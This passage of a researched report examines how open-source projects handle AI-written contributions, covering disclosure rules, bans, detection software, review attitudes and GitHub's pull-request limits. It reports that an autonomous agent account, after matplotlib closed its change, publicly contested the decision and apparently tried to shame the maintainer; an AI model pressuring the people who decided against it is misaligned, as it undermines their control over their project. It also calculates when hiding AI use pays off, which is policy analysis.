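Contributors have reason to worry that disclosing AI use will count against them. Some kernel maintainers said they would use disclosures to set priorities, and a low-priority patch may wait for months without anybody rejecting it. The maintainers of Mypy, a Python type checker, close newcomers' pull requests that are mostly LLM-generated with little human input. A newcomer who discloses AI use there may give them grounds to close her pull request, although fully describing her own testing and changes could also help her.

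Several projects promise not to punish disclosure. The developers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, write that there is "no penalty for using AI tools". Kornia's maintainers accept that the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work is blurred, and won't penalise anyone for choosing the wrong label. The policy of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and asks for transparency only so that reviewers know what to look for.

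These promises are most believable where the maintainers use AI heavily themselves, as PicoClaw's do. But even a sincere promise can't spare contributors extra scrutiny, because reviewers ask about AI partly so that they can examine the patch more closely. That means more questions, more delay and a better chance that somebody finds a fault. This may be fair, but contributors who don't disclose their AI use avoid it.

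Deno's maintainers also threaten to reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed AI use. A contributor who writes unusually tidy code by hand could therefore lose her patch, and she would have trouble proving that she hadn't used AI. Disputes like this can also affect how people treat each other. Hora and colleagues report that developers of the compiler toolkit LLVM have argued publicly about how their AI policy fits with the project's code of conduct and with everyday practice.

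A hypothetical example shows when hiding AI use would improve a contributor's chances. Suppose a project merges 50% of patches with disclosed AI use and 70% of similar patches that seem to be written without AI, and rejects any patch in which it discovers hidden AI use. If maintainers discover one case in five, a contributor who hides AI use has a 56% chance of success, compared with 50% for one who discloses it. If they discover two in five, the chance falls to 42%. The two choices are equal when maintainers catch about 29% of cases. Banning contributors who are caught would make hiding AI use even less attractive, especially to those who want to contribute again. A project can also improve honest contributors' chances by reviewing disclosed patches more fairly. If it merged 60% of them, disclosure would be the better choice even if maintainers caught only 15% of cases.

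## Why do some projects accept AI code without special conditions?

A project can avoid arguments about disclosure by not asking for it. The developers of ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, tell contributors that they needn't mention AI because it is "a normal developer's tool", like a keyboard. Hora and Robbes examined 118 AI policies and found only four that expressly make disclosure optional. Another of the four belongs to goose, an AI agent whose developers say it would be "odd" if a contributor hadn't used AI.

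Most maintainers who say they judge the code, not the tool used to write it, still have at least one rule about AI. But their approach is the main alternative to a ban.

### The case for judging the patch

If the player whose emulator froze sends in a fix that makes the emulator stop recognizing the second controller, the bug is equally annoying whether she or a model wrote it. The project already has tests, coding standards and reviewers to catch such bugs. Most of the specific faults that maintainers reported in the Namur study, such as fixes that fixed nothing, would also justify rejecting a human's patch, so a maintainer could reject nearly all of that slop without deciding who or what wrote it.

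curl takes this approach to code. Its contributor guide accepts patches written with AI if they are clear, follow the coding standards, come with documentation and tests, and meet "all the normal requirements we have". Contributors must also make sure they have the right to submit the code, with or without AI. curl doesn't use sign-off lines, so nobody has to certify the DCO. This spares contributors the trouble of choosing a clause, but the contributor who unknowingly copied the Linux network driver would be no better able to meet curl's requirement.

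Rules about tools are also hard to enforce, as Stenberg found with curl's security reports. According to LWN, he added a form that required people to declare AI use, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He tried banning people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Many of them wanted bounty money, so people who contribute code without pay may be more honest.

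Another argument is that maintainers use AI themselves, so it may seem unfair to forbid newcomers to use it. In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg writes that AI review bots can often still find one or two problems in a complicated change after the human reviewers have run out of objections. The bots are sometimes wrong, but most of their findings are worth fixing before the merge. However, Stenberg knows curl well enough to dismiss a bot's mistake easily, and a newcomer may not. So the maintainers' own AI use is a good argument for letting people who know the program use AI, but a weaker one for accepting AI code from anybody.

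### Does the tool tell a reviewer anything?

Linebender, a group that develops graphics software, has a good reply to the claim that only the code matters. Under its policy, code a contributor wrote and code she read after an LLM wrote it don't deserve the same scrutiny. In the group's experience, people overestimate how well they understand code from an agent that took a lot of initiative.

Suppose two contributors submit identical 40-line patches to fix a freeze. One spent an evening tracing the bug and writing the fix, while the other had a model write it and read the result for ten minutes. Either both patches work or neither does. But a reviewer who doesn't yet know whether they work has more reason to expect an unnoticed mistake from the second contributor. Ignoring the use of AI would be harmless if reviewers caught every fault, but RPCS3's team merged AI-written changes that it later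 had to revert.

This may be why even relaxed projects ask contributors to disclose AI use. Oh My Zsh's developers write that they aren't there "to gatekeep how you get your work done", yet they ask contributors to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully". OpenClaw's developers welcome AI pull requests but ask for transparency, for a reason close to Linebender's.

curl is less neutral about reports than about code. People who find a problem with AI must say so, check it carefully and preferably describe it in their own words. The maintainers immediately ban anyone who submits an invented report. Even for code, the guide advises contributors that if somebody can spot AI's help, "you have more work to do". That is reasonable advice about quality, but it also gives people an incentive to hide their use of AI. The guide warns that AI tools "frequently generate inaccurate or fabricated results",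 which fits the reports of 2025 better than the mostly accurate ones Stenberg described in October 2026.

The developers of transformers, the library with the most flagged pull requests in the Namur study, also welcome AI-assisted contributions. But they require contributors to coordinate the work, limit its scope and verify the result, to keep the review load manageable. Welcoming AI-assisted work may have attracted some of the slop, though a popular library for running AI models would probably receive plenty anyway.

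"Quality first" and ordinary conditions are hard to tell apart. Two people independently classified the projects in Yang and colleagues' study, and they disagreed mostly over which of these two groups a project belonged in.

Debian, a long-established version of Linux, took a nearly neutral position in a vote that ended on 28 August. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI, and it encourages contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't require it, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Debian's reviewers still have to judge a contribution mainly by the change itself.

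### The dispute at Node.js

The largest argument over this approach began on 22 January 2026, when Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js technical steering committee, opened a pull request for what *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026) calls "a first-class virtual file system". It would let programs treat data in memory like files on a disk, which is useful for testing and for packing an application into a single file.

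This was the 19,000-line pull request made with Claude Code. heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* gives its length as more than 21,000 lines and reports that Collina disclosed his use of AI and said he had thoroughly reviewed the result. He had focused on the architecture and the design of the interface other programmers would use. The usual complaints about anonymous strangers and hidden AI use didn't apply, so the case was a fairly clean test of whether people objected to AI code itself.

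By 19 March, Fedor Indutny, a long-standing Node.js contributor, had started a petition called *No AI code in Node.js Core* (Node Weekly, 2026). It asked the steering committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development and to refuse LLM-generated rewrites of Node's internals. It argued that Node.js runs on millions of servers and that its reputation rests on code people wrote carefully by hand over many years. That objection would apply even if Collina's code were flawless.

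Node Weekly found that commenters on Reddit mostly supported AI but opposed pull requests of more than 10,000 lines. They were applying the tool-neutral argument, since a 19,000-line patch is hard to review whoever wrote it. However, AI makes such patches much quicker to produce, so reviewers would presumably see more of them.

Some of the project's members were already experimenting with AI. Minutes from the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, mention a trial of OpenAI's Codex there in March. In April the developers discussed the dispute at a summit in London. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes "a lot of diverse opinions", including on whether a ban was feasible or desirable. Disclosure was also controversial, since it might help reviewers but might raise further legal and ethical concerns. One proposal was to require a short design document and the maintainers' agreement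 before anyone submits a large pull request.

Collina then split off a smaller version of the feature. According to the steering committee's 6 May minutes (Node.js, 2026), this version was to wait for the project's AI policy, and the committee planned to check whether Indutny still objected to the draft. Three weeks later Rafael Gonzaga, who had proposed the policy, said nobody had communicated for two weeks and the committee could consider the objections dismissed. The minutes of that meeting (Node.js, 2026) don't record a vote on the petition's question.

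Node.js released a minimal version of the feature before the AI guidelines. *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026) lists that version among the changes released on 24 June. The guidelines followed on 26 August (du Hamel, 2026, *Node.js 26.8.0 (Current)*). Collina's original pull request was still open in July and had grown to 133 commits.

The petitioners lost on their main demand. They may have helped make the patch smaller and better tested, though Collina might have split it anyway. According to the change history (mcollina, 2026), he added tests until they ran at least 95% of the lines in every file of the new feature. Running a line doesn't prove that it does the right thing, especially if a model wrote both the code and its test.

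The version of Node.js' *AI use policy and guidelines* proposed in July lets contributors use any tool, but tells them to check the tests by hand against the feature's intended behavior and not to let an LLM judge whether the code is correct. They must understand every change, and "I'm not sure. The AI did it" is never an acceptable explanation. They should acknowledge AI help honestly, although the guidelines recommend keeping brand names out of commit messages to avoid giving companies free marketing. Automated tools may not open pull requests without advance approval, and nobody may use AI to claim the easy tasks set aside for newcomers.

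These are special conditions for AI, so Node.js ended up with the same kind of policy as most projects that allow AI code. Its size rule, however, applies equally to AI and human-written code. Under *Large pull requests*, contributors should avoid any pull request with a net change of more than 5,000 lines (lines added minus lines deleted) unless it is effectively unavoidable, for instance when adding another project's code that Node.js needs. Collina's patch was nearly four times that size. The rule addresses the reviewers' most practical complaint better than an AI ban would, because it also covers a hand-written patch of 19,000 lines. But it does nothing about the petitioners' wish to keep Node's core human-written, and somebody could still send a hundred small AI patches. The August release also included Collina's change documenting a limit on open pull requests.

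### Do better models weaken the case for bans?

Some of the reasons for bans have become weaker. Stenberg complained about AI slop for much of 2025, but by late 2026 he was crediting AI with helping newcomers contribute to curl. Bun's developers released a version that Claude had translated into Rust, and it fixed many more known bugs than it introduced. Neither case is a comparison of AI and human code under the same conditions, and Bun had expert supervision and an unusually large budget. But both cases are hard to reconcile with Kelley's description of LLM contributions as "invariably garbage".

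In October, Stenberg still called the quality of curl's AI-assisted pull requests uneven. Strangers send maintainers code from all kinds of models, including old and cheap ones, and some don't check the output. A ban that was sensible in 2025 could therefore remain sensible for a while after the best models stopped making the mistakes that prompted it.

Projects have moved in different directions. QEMU's Bennée reported trouble with AI-written bug reports, then suggested in the same article that the people sending them also propose patches. Meilisearch's developers barred AI code from outside contributors only months after allowing it with disclosure.

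Whether a project should relax its ban as models improve depends on why it adopted the ban. OBS's maintainers worried about plausible but wrong code, so they have good reason to relax their rule if the code is usually right. RPCS3 would also have less reason to worry about regressions, although a model can't easily test a fix on thousands of games and several operating systems.

Better code doesn't address concerns about copyright, because copied code can be excellent. The 35 lines from the Linux driver worked because somebody had already written and tested them. A future model might copy less or come with a better filter, but a low bug rate wouldn't be evidence of either. QEMU's developers would need evidence about copying or clearer law. Better code is even less likely to resolve Gentoo's objections to how AI companies behave.

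Better models could make it harder to train newcomers. Projects such as Godot rely on bug fixes to teach newcomers the code. A newcomer whose model gets every fix right on the first attempt has less reason to learn why the old code failed. She may also submit more and gain confidence, as Stenberg thinks curl's newcomers have. Maintainers who play contributor poker need to know whether she will later be able to work without supervision, which is hard to judge from a perfect patch.

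Reviewing is the most complicated case, because better code takes less time to check but may arrive in larger amounts. In the earlier example, volunteers could review only ten of the forty pull requests they received each week. If better models halve the reviewing time, the volunteers can review twenty. But if people also send twice as many, sixty of the eighty will have to wait. More of those sixty would be worth having, so the project would lose more by ignoring them than it lost by ignoring low-quality code.

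curl's security reports followed roughly this path. In a post from April that Willison quotes, Stenberg described the change from an "AI slop tsunami" to a "plain security report tsunami" with many really good reports. He was spending hours a day on them. A ban on AI would have cut his workload, but it would also have kept out reports of real flaws. Limits on how much each person can send are a better fit for this problem, since they don't require maintainers to refuse good work merely because a model helped with it.

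### Why not ask the model directly?

The best argument against accepting AI code from strangers is that a maintainer could give the problem to his own model. If the result is wrong, he can correct the model immediately instead of waiting for a stranger to paste the maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back the answer. This argument gets stronger as models improve.

The developers of Ash, a framework for building applications, make a similar point in their *AI POLICY*: "If we want to talk to an AI, we will ask them ourselves." They are referring to conversation and still accept AI-written code, but the same reasoning applies to code when the contributor has done little more than pass on a prompt. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests in the Namur study were linked to an issue, so the maintainers often already had the description a model would need and gained little from having someone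 else give it to one.

The player with the frozen emulator has more to offer because she has the Mac and the controller, and can discover that the model's first two fixes fail and the third works. She may also pay for the model and spend her evening testing. A maintainer who prompts the model himself has to do that work or find someone who can. If he has 200 pull requests waiting, a cheap model doesn't give him more time to test.

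She would struggle to prove that she did the work, because a stranger who tested nothing could submit the same six lines. The maintainer may find a precise account of when the emulator freezes, which controller causes it and which fixes failed more useful than the patch. He could then write the code himself, with or without AI. QEMU's rules allow something like this, since they refuse AI-written patches but accept AI-written bug reports. Zig bans finding bugs with an LLM, which excludes the part of her work that the maintainers would find hardest to replace.

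The argument also applies to code written by hand. If a maintainer's own model can produce a good six-line fix in minutes, he has less need for a human-written one too, unless he hopes its author will keep contributing. The argument therefore supports choosing contributors more carefully, and only partly supports banning AI.

curl's maintainers already use AI to review code and could ask it for fixes. Yet they were on course to merge work from more first-time authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, so they evidently still found many strangers' patches worth the trouble.

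## Can maintainers recognise AI code, and do the rules change behaviour?

Maintainers can often spot AI-written code that nobody checked, but they have no reliable way to recognise a careful person's AI-assisted patch. Detection software isn't reliable either. In an October 2026 test, when set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, the best detector missed about half of the files that AI had helped to write. Projects with AI policies seem to get more disclosure of AI use, but researchers still list whether the rules reduce bad submissions as a question for future work.

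### Which signs are proof?

The clearest sign of AI code is a tool's signature. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" trailer with their own name, and a contributor who leaves it in has more or less admitted using the tool. The trailer doesn't show whether the agent wrote 200 lines or corrected one. A missing trailer shows nothing, because contributors can delete it, and the maintainers of Requests tell them to. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes crediting an AI as "strategic communication rather than simple transparency", so even honest contributors may be thinking about how the credit will look.

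Sometimes the account is openly an agent, so maintainers don't have to work out whether AI wrote the code. NDTV reported that in February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which ran on the agent platform OpenClaw, sent matplotlib a change that made some code about 36% faster in benchmarks. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project reserves certain beginner-level tasks for people. The agent then objected to the rule in a comment urging reviewers to "judge the code, not the coder".

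Most other signs are only grounds for suspicion. A call to a function that doesn't exist is very good evidence that nobody ran that part of the patch. It is weaker evidence of AI, because a person may remember the function from an older version of the library or from a different library.

*What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, an article about the GCC compilers' rules, quotes a maintainer of manual pages who looks for uneven quality. In his experience, AI code from occasional contributors often gets something basic wrong two lines away from doing the same thing perfectly. He finds it "easy to tell" when code is AI-generated, except in trivial changes. But like Kelley at Zig, he can't know how many AI-assisted patches he mistook for human work.

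A long, generic description may show only that a model wrote the description. The contributor might have written the code herself and used a model to describe it because her English is poor. That would still break Zig's rules, but most projects that allow AI code would consider it minor.

A new account that opens many pull requests in a day probably belongs to someone using automation, though an enthusiastic beginner can also send several small fixes. Looking for such bursts also misses many cases, since most senders in the Namur study had only one flagged pull request. Being new to a project is much weaker evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that more than 67.5% of AI-co-authored pull requests came from people who had no earlier code in the project, but many people who write code by hand are also new.

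Reviewers learn more by asking questions. Suppose a player submits a fix for an emulator that freezes, and the maintainer asks her why it clears the controller's state before closing the connection. If she replies with three paragraphs about the importance of state management, she hasn't explained the change. She may have copied it from a model, a forum or another emulator, but the maintainer doesn't need to know which. Many projects allow him to close the pull request solely because she can't explain it.

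However, this test will probably become less useful. Cro recognised people who pasted in an LLM's replies partly because the replies repeated the model's mistakes. If the model's answer is correct and specific, the maintainer can't tell whether the contributor understood it.

### How good is detection software?

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector from two versions of a small language model, one trained on AI-written code and the other on human-written code. The detector compares how well the two versions predict each small piece of a file. A comment like "Safely restore the controller state" might be easier for the AI-trained version to predict, and "stupid pad bug again" easier for the human-trained one. The detector flags a file as AI-written if the AI-trained version does sufficiently better over the whole file.

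The detector's test set had 11,773 files that AI had written or changed and 2,541 that people had written alone. The AI code came from fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. When set to flag 1% of the human files, the best versions of the detector caught 48.4% of the AI-involved ones, on average across six ways of using AI. Detection was no harder for four models whose code was not in the training data, which is encouraging because maintainers don't know which model a stranger used.

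One of those versions, at a looser threshold chosen for the highest accuracy, caught about 64% of AI-involved files. Its overall accuracy was 73%, lower than the 82% it would have scored by labelling every file AI-involved, because most of the test files were.

The detector did much worse on small edits. When AI had written less than a fifth of a file, the detector's versions caught only 8 to 12% of the files at the strict threshold. When the typical AI passage was four lines or shorter, they did little better than chance. Given one AI-involved file and one human-written file, they would pick the AI-involved one about 51 to 55% of the time. The detector would therefore probably miss a six-line AI-written fix to an emulator.

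The detector also relies heavily on comments. One version caught 47.1% of AI-involved files with their comments and 21.4% without them. A contributor hiding AI use could therefore more than halve the chance of detection by deleting the comments. Xu and colleagues consider their figures an upper bound on what the detector would achieve in practice.

A maintainer without a detector might ask a chatbot whether a patch looks AI-written. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models this way, along with three dedicated detectors. It used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and seven from different AI tools.

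Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, had an accuracy of 50% against every tool because they labelled practically everything AI-written, including the human solutions. A project that relied on either would have wrongly accused almost every human author in the test.

The chatbots' results varied widely. GPT-5-mini did best, scoring from 0.75 to 0.95 for recognising human solutions, where 1 is perfect. But when Djire told it to consider details such as names, comments and the code's purpose first, its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. The same instructions helped some other models. A maintainer who asks a chatbot can't tell whether the wording of the question makes the answer better or worse.

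Djire attributes the dedicated detectors' failure to their age, which is why the title mentions a "half-life". That explanation is doubtful, because the AI solutions came from a dataset published in 2024, about when those two detectors were new. They may instead have failed because the code was of an unfamiliar kind. In either case, a detector that did well in its original test may still fail on a project's pull requests. Djire's test was also small, and the tools that wrote the solutions, such as StarCoder and CodeWhisperer, are now old.

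### How many people would a detector wrongly accuse?

Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests a year, each changing one file, and 300 of them involve AI. The 30% is a plausible assumption. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026, though that is a share of projects, not pull requests.

At the strict threshold, Xu and colleagues' detector would catch 145 of the 300 AI-written pull requests. It would also wrongly flag seven of the 700 human-written ones (1%), so about one accusation in twenty would be false.

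| Situation | AI use caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 145 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 5% |
| Strict threshold, but AI wrote less than a fifth of each file | 36 of 300 | 7 of 700 | 16% |
| Strict threshold, but only 100 pull requests involve AI | 48 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 16% |
| Looser threshold | 193 of 300 | 61 of 700 | 24% |

The third row matters for a project with a ban. If the ban leads fewer people to submit AI code, a larger share of accusations will be false, even with the same detector.

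The looser threshold catches 48 more AI-involved pull requests than the strict one, but it also wrongly flags 54 more people. That might be tolerable if maintainers only used the result to decide whom to question, but it would be a very poor basis for banning anyone.

Even the strict threshold is risky for regular contributors. Someone who writes 50 pull requests by hand has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't independent, because a person's style stays much the same from one patch to the next. The detector may never flag most people but repeatedly flag a few whose own code looks like a model's.

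The detector would also wrongly flag human-written code more often in some languages. Xu and colleagues ran it on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few people had AI help. At the strict setting, one version flagged 0.35% of the C++ files, 2.2% of the C files and 4.3% of the files in Dart, a language for building apps. QEMU and the Linux kernel are written mainly in C, so a threshold that seems acceptable on average might wrongly flag too much of their code.

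Overall, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of those older files (107 to 158 files), depending on its version. These are the best-documented false positives, because the age of the repositories makes AI authorship very unlikely. When the detector judged single lines instead of whole files, it wrongly flagged 17% of them, so a tool that highlighted suspicious lines for a reviewer would mark about one line in six of a typical human-written file.

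Confirming that a maintainer has falsely accused somebody is much harder. The contributor can explain her choices or show earlier drafts, but a model could have helped with both. Raskin and colleagues relied on the maintainers' judgement, so they can't say who was right when maintainers flagged a pull request only because of how it looked. Nobody can therefore calculate a false-accusation rate for maintainers like the one for software. If maintainers were wrong about only 2% of human-written pull requests, they would falsely accuse 14 people in the example, twice as many as the strict detector.

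### What do reviewers do when they suspect AI?

Suspicion can affect a contributor even if nobody accuses her. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people with code review experience, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept various changes without asking for more explanation, first from a human and then from an AI. All the changes had passed the automatic tests.

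| Type of change | Likely to accept from a human | Likely to accept from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for refactoring, where a reviewer has to trust the contributor's claim that nothing else will change. It is small for security code because reviewers wanted an explanation from almost every contributor.

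The survey probably overstates these gaps. The question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, which may have encouraged lower ratings. The survey also recorded only what reviewers said they would do. *On Autopilot?* looked at actual pull requests and found that projects merged AI-co-authored ones significantly faster, with little feedback. But AI involvement was visible in those pull requests, and many probably went to projects that already welcomed it. Maintainers may be less receptive to a stranger's patch that merely looks AI-written.

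Reviewers cared about more than whether AI wrote the code. When asked what made them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 64.9% of them chose a vague or generic AI-written description. About half chose a very large change that the contributor hadn't split up, and the same number chose missing tests. Contributors can fix all of these problems without giving up AI.

Most reviewers (55.6%) also said that if they suspected a newcomer had used AI to send in a quick patch and disappear, they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. Only 12.6% would close apparently unedited AI output. Written policies are harsher: the most common measure against slop in Hora and colleagues' study was to close the pull request with little or no review. This difference may exist because projects with such rules had more slop to deal with, or because reviewers described themselves as more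 patient than they are.

Suspicion of AI use also leads some reviewers to teach less, according to the survey's written answers. One reviewer had stopped writing long educational comments on pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. Others gave shorter, blunter feedback and said they were checking the code for safety more than teaching its author. A newcomer whose hand-written patch looks generated could lose that teaching without learning why. A project like Zig, which reviews newcomers' code to gain future maintainers, could lose one this way.

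### Do AI policies change what contributors do?

The largest study of this question is *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, from August 2026. They analysed 385 AI policies and sorted the rules into five areas: transparency, responsibility, attribution, constraints and enforcement. They also examined projects that adopted a policy and, according to Hora and colleagues, found more disclosure of AI use, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussions during review.

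*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also mentions "differences in code-quality outcomes", which could mean better or worse code. Neither summary gives effect sizes or describes a comparison group, so both are weak evidence that the policies caused the changes.

A comparison group matters here because AI use was rising everywhere. In an invented example, contributors disclose AI use in 5% of a project's pull requests before it adopts a policy and in 20% afterwards. If disclosure at similar projects without a policy rises from 5% to 15% over the same period, the policy could account for only 5 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

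"Richer" discussion may mean that contributors explain their changes better, or that reviewers have to ask more questions. More questions would add to the workload that many of these policies are supposed to reduce.

The summaries don't separate bans from permissive rules. Hora and colleagues report that the policies mostly regulate AI use and seldom prohibit it, so the overall results probably reflect permissive projects more than bans. Disclosure is also a poor measure of a ban's effect. Zig forbids even mentioning LLM use, so disclosure there should fall to nearly zero whether people stop using AI or only stop admitting it.

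Other evidence on compliance is patchy. Only about 10% of the changes going into Linux 7.3 carried the kernel's AI tag. Few contributors in the Namur study disclosed AI use at the start, but not all the projects in that study required disclosure.

A participant in the forum discussion *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* described an experiment with 107 people. The researchers paid those in the control group to program for 30 minutes without AI, and about a quarter apparently used it anyway. The participant concluded that if a project banned AI, people would "just do it anyway and lie about it".

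This is a second-hand account, and paid strangers may behave differently from volunteers who care about a project. It also supports the view that rules do change behaviour about as well. If a quarter of the group ignored the instruction, three-quarters apparently followed it, although nobody was well placed to enforce it. A ban that kept out three-quarters of AI-written patches would save reviewers a lot of work.

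### Is a ban worth having if people can evade it?

Defenders of bans say a rule can be useful even if maintainers don't catch everyone who breaks it. It may deter people from submitting AI code, shorten arguments with those who submit it anyway, and let maintainers close a pull request quickly. Cro's reply to critics of Zig's ban also doesn't depend on catching every LLM user.

In the debate about GCC's policy, one commenter made the main objection to such rules: "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another commenter, dskoll, replied that people who break rules on purpose "eventually slip up", because they have to answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story straight for years.

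That argument is good for regular contributors but much weaker for somebody who sends one patch and leaves, because she doesn't have to keep her story consistent over time. Projects get a lot of their slop from such people. A ban probably deters them only if they read it, and kanzure doubted at Bitcoin Core that they would. Bans may therefore work best on the careful, honest AI users whom Zig also risks losing.

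Whether a ban shortens arguments depends on how obvious the AI use is. If a contributor has left a tool's signature in the commit, the maintainer can point to the rule and close the pull request. If the contributor denies using AI, they have a new argument that neither can settle, because testing a patch shows only whether it fixes the bug, not whether a model wrote it. Disputes can continue even when the AI use is clear. The matplotlib agent published more after its first complaint, and NDTV's headline describes an attempt to shame the developer publicly.

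Closing patches quickly is the most convincing of the three benefits. Maintainers at QEMU and Zig can reject a patch they suspect is AI-generated without first finding a bug in it, which saves time even if they are right only most of the time. But they may reject a good hand-written patch by mistake. A rule that contributors must understand their code avoids that problem, because maintainers can enforce it without accusing anyone of using AI.

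None of the studies measures how much a ban contributes to any of these effects. Raskin and colleagues recorded how quickly maintainers closed slop, but didn't compare projects with and without bans. Hora and colleagues name questions for future research: whether people follow AI policies, whether measures against slop reduce it, and how those measures affect legitimate contributors.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of six organisations' policies, proposes having autonomous agents send contributions to repositories with stricter and looser rules. Researchers would measure how often the agents misbehave, how much of the maintainers' time they take up and how good their code is. This could show whether strict rules save time once a pull request has arrived, but not how many people read a ban and decide not to send one. To measure that, researchers would have to count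 submissions before and after a project adopts a ban, and compare the change with that in similar projects without one.

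## How do projects limit who may submit code, and what does that cost newcomers?

Some projects limit who may send code, or how much, so that maintainers don't have to work out whether AI wrote it. Hora and colleagues found few such limits in written AI policies, but GitHub has made them much easier to adopt since February 2026. The limits can save reviewers a lot of time, though some of the newcomers they turn away might have become maintainers.

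### Switches and caps on GitHub

On 13 February GitHub added two settings for limiting pull requests (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). A project can turn pull requests off completely, which also hides existing ones, or it can let only collaborators open them while everyone else can still read and comment. A project can reverse either choice, and according to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*, turning pull requests back on restores the hidden ones.

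GitHub then announced a milder option on 17 June, in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Maintainers can cap how many pull requests each person without write access has open at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close one, or wait for the project to merge one, before opening another. Pull requests from a person's AI agent count towards that person's cap, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a bypass list. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

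If eight people each send five pull requests in a week, a cap of two open pull requests per person leaves at most 16 open at once. The same cap has no effect if forty people send one each. Most senders in the Namur study had only one flagged pull request, so a cap would miss a lot of slop. The cap also counts only open pull requests, so if a maintainer closes a bad patch within minutes, its sender can immediately submit another.

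Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that needed almost identical reviews, and that AI had made this worse. A cap should work well for that problem. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub published these comments to promote the feature and gave no before-and-after counts. GitHub also acknowledged that a per-project cap doesn't stop somebody who sends pull requests to hundreds of projects.

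GitHub lets a project cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000. Choinière (2026, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*) chose a cap of 20 for GRASS, a mapping program, to avoid bothering regular contributors. He put nobody on the list of users who can bypass the cap, partly in case somebody hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

In late June GitHub also let projects restrict who may open issues. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) found little opposition to this change, but one developer had called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because they would keep new people out. The developer wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. That would be fairer to newcomers if detection worked, but an agent can submit code through its owner's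 ordinary account. GitHub plans to exempt people from caps automatically, based on signals such as account age or how many of their pull requests a project has merged.

### Why tldraw stopped taking outsiders' code

Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, writes code with AI and expects his team to do the same. Outsiders began sending tldraw pull requests that looked good and passed the tests, and the project merged some of them. Ruiz (2026) writes in *Stay away from my trash!* that he then noticed these contributors usually ignored the project's template and often abandoned large patches without signing the licence agreement. Some had dozens of pull requests open across dozens of projects.

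Part of the trouble came from a command Ruiz had set up to make Claude turn his hasty notes about bugs into detailed issues. When a note was too vague, Claude sometimes invented a bug or proposed a useless solution. Ruiz would have caught these errors when he came back to the issue, but outsiders' agents treated the issues as accurate and sent fixes for bugs that didn't exist. Before AI, hardly anyone would have spent an evening on one of his vague notes. Two-thirds of the slop in the Namur study was linked to an issue, but tldraw's experience shows that a linked issue doesn't prove the work was worth doing.

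Ruiz also questions whether he needs outsiders' code. Years earlier, he had submitted new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. Its maintainers closed his pull request and asked him to discuss the idea first, then merged a new version after several rounds of design work. He now thinks the discussion was the valuable part, and that with today's tools writing the final code would be "almost ceremonial". tldraw still welcomes outsiders' bug reports and ideas.

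In January Ruiz described the closure as the best option at least until GitHub gave maintainers better controls. GitHub released its first new settings a month later, but Latent Space reports that he reaffirmed the policy about five months after announcing it. His doubts about the value of outside code seem to have mattered more than the missing controls.

Ladybird, a web browser with more than 1,200 past contributors, stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June. Outsiders can't send patches by email or through issues either, according to The Stack's *Cult browser project cuts off community committers*. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explained that the project was preparing its first test release and wanted fewer people to be responsible for the code. He also no longer treats the effort behind a large patch as "a reasonable proxy for good faith" (quoted in Willison,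 2026).

Joplin, a note-taking program, has temporarily paused pull requests from everyone except long-term contributors. In *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, a maintainer says he now takes far longer to review an AI-written feature than somebody takes to generate it. One newcomer, who described himself as an experienced developer, had spent a lot of time making Joplin's web clipper save YouTube videos with their transcripts. The project closed his pull requests without review, and he was considering keeping the changes in his own fork.

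### Approval before the patch

A project can also ask people to get a task approved before they write code. Robles and German found this rule at six of the 209 projects they studied, including ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The player with the frozen emulator would first describe the freeze and wait for a maintainer to accept it as a bug. The maintainer would read a paragraph before deciding whether he wanted her patch. Godot requires something similar only from newcomers who want to add features or reorganise code.

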